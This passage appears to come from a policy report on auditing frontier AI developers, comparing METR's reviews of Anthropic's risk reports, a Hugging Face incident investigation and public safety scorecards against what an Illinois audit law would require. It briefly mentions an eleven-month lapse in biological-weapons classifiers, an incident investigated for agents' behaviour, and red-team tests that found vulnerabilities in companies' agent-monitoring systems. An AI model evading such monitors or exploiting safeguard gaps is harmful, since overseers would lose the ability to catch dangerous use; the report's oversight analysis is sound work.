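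METR also published its verdict on the July models late, 113 days after the date it described. By then, Anthropic had finished training two more internal models, one in August or September and another in September or October. METR partly solved this problem by publishing its October assessment on the same day as the July one. An auditor whose report covers a past period should state which newer models its conclusions do not cover.

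### A gap outside both reviews

Anthropic's August report also disclosed a real case similar to the invented one at Developer A, where the gap lasted 61 days. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026.

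METR's two reviews of the August report covered the sections on misalignment and automated research. The safeguard gap appears in the section on chemical and biological weapons, so neither review independently confirms its dates, cause or repair. Someone who heard that METR had reviewed the report twice and called the risk low both times could easily assume that it had also examined the biological safeguards. An Illinois audit would have to cover the whole framework, so a gap in a promised safeguard would fall within its scope.

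As with Developer A's vetted customers, the gap's severity grade would depend on who the contractors were and which other safeguards applied to them, not only on the number of chats. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the gap, but an auditor would still want to test the repair and look for other routes that lack a classifier.

Who chooses the sections for review also matters. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was set up to be independent of the company's management, may request an outside review of the company's risk report but had not done so. If the Trust or a regulator picked at least one section for each review, managers could not steer reviewers away from the weakest one.

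### What a regulator could use

The table compares the three main reviews on the elements an audit report needs.

| | Review of the February research argument | Hugging Face investigation | November assessment and companion review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yardstick | Anthropic's claim that the risk was very low | seven questions about the incident | Anthropic's threshold of two years' progress in one |
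| Time | 52 days | six days on site | about 11 weeks |
| Developer's control of the text | veto and redaction, neither used | redaction, with limits on quotation | redaction of most of the key evidence |
| Grading | minor, significant or critical | facts and estimates about the agents' behaviour | risk "low"; threshold "plausibly" crossed |
| Cause | flaws in the survey and the reasoning | impossible tasks and a shared system | about 80% of the speed-up attributed to AI |
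| Remedy and deadline | better surveys and indicators; no deadline | planned repairs out of scope | Anthropic promised new measures; no date for each |
| Follow-up | second version, based on expected corrections | two return visits for better data, none to test repairs | Anthropic promised its own report |

These reviews include some information that the statutory lists don't require. METR opens its recent reviews by stating what the developer had the right to redact and whether redactions affected the conclusions. The Illinois act requires the developer to describe and justify its redactions, but it doesn't require anyone to say whether a reader could still check the result. METR also published its dates of access and, for the February argument, an account of how the expected corrections changed its findings, neither of which the act requires from an auditor.

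These documents would be much less useful for imposing a penalty. In its review of the February argument, METR tested whether the evidence supported a claim, not whether the company broke a commitment. The November documents come closer to showing a violation because they use the company's own threshold, but a finding that the threshold was "plausibly crossed" would not prove one.

Some of METR's other work covers things these three do not. In October 2025, it published its recommendations on how OpenAI had tested gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, together with OpenAI's follow-up. In 2026, outside researchers spent three weeks each at Anthropic and OpenAI testing the systems each company uses to monitor its own agents, and found new vulnerabilities at both. These exercises resemble an auditor's test of a control, because the researchers attacked the safeguards themselves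 instead of reading about them.

METR's 2026 *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, none of which had the right to approve publication. Even so, METR warned that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". A regulator should take that warning seriously, because a company has a good deal of influence over a review if it can decline the next one.

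### Scorecards based on public evidence

Outside organisations can also grade developers without an invitation. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, uses public evidence to recommend changes to companies in its AI Safety Index, and SaferAI scored the 12 frameworks it reviewed in much the same way. A scorecard can include a company that refuses every reviewer and judge all companies by the same criteria, and developers cannot redact it.

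Outside reviewers who score companies on their public documents can't see what those documents leave out. In July 2026, nobody scoring Anthropic's public documents could have known about the eleven-month gap in its classifiers. A month later, after Anthropic had disclosed the gap, a reviewer would have had to decide whether to lower the company's score for the gap or raise it for the disclosure. Giving more weight to the gap could reward companies that don't disclose their own.

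Recommendations based on public evidence also tend to concern what a company should promise or publish. For example, "Set a measurable risk threshold" is useful advice, and anyone can check whether the company followed it. But a reviewer would have to see Developer A's deployment tool before recommending that the company block unsigned releases. Scorecards are therefore most useful to auditors during planning, when they decide which records to request first.
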